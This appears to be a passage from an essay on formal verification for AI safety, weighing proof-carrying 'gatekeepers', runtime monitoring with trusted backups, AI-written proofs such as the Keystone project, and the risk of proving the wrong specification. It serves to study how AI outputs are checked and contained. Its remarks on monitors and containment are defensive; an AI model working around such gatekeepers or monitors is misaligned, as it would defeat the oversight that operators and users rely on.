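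**Can a verifier handle the network?** The two sides are closer on this question than the dispute suggests. Omohundro agrees that propagating bounds through Transformers is unlikely to be practical. He proposes a "gatekeeper" that places no limits on what the AI computes but requires a proof with each solution before it can affect the world. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, written by a supporter of formal methods, calls verifying the learned component itself a "nonstarter" because the proofs would require too many resources. A gatekeeper avoids the need for those proofs but works only for tasks with a specification. One commenter asked what share of economically valuable work those tasks represent.

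Dickson notes that a customer who receives a proof about a chatbot can't tell whether they are connected to that same chatbot, so proofs would need to be backed by continuous inspections. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification as part of a portfolio of methods, but many papers substantially overclaim. Ammann suggests monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a trusted backup if observations contradict the world model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that anyone who had a guarantee wouldn't need monitoring. His objection is fair when the promise is unconditional safety, but a conditional guarantee does need monitoring to detect when its conditions fail.

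His strongest complaint is that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to show that guarantees are feasible, but cite current and near-future AI in general to show that guarantees are important. An auditor can avoid this mistake by naming the component that each proof covers. The proof about the refund checker is useful for limiting payments, but it isn't evidence that the model is honest.

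### Do AI-written proofs change the balance?

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. Since an auditor has to trust only the proof checker, such systems make the ordinary software around a model much easier to verify.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an ambitious project funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The project aims to use AI to build software for running language models, with machine-checked proofs that the software is correct. Such software saves time by processing many requests together and reusing earlier calculations, and the proofs would show that the optimised version still carries out the intended computation. The specification will have to state how much rounding error is acceptable. A successful proof would let an auditor apply findings about a simple reference version to the deployed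 one, but the model could still give harmful answers.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its research agenda, and expects AI coding agents to make verification practical for more infrastructure without eliminating every risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also names AI-written code and containment measures as targets for proof, and says current methods can't give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

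AI might also help analyze the network itself. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a program that extracted the algorithm a small network had learned for addition and rewrote it in Python. A verification tool then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. Addition is a toy task with an exact right answer, so this is weak evidence about language models. A better prover might still find short proofs that people have missed about larger networks, if such proofs exist.

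Many of the properties auditors would most like to prove are probably false. If even one prompt makes a model reveal a secret, no prover can show that the model never reveals it. To guarantee that, the developer would have to change the model or put a checker around it.

Better provers don't ensure that the specification is right. Suppose an AI system assumes that refund amounts are in cents and proves that a shop's refund checker never accepts an amount above 20,000, or $200. If the payment system treats the number as dollars, the proof is still valid, but the shop can pay out $20,000. As proofs become easier to produce, an auditor should spend less time on how to prove a theorem and more on whether it is the right theorem to prove.
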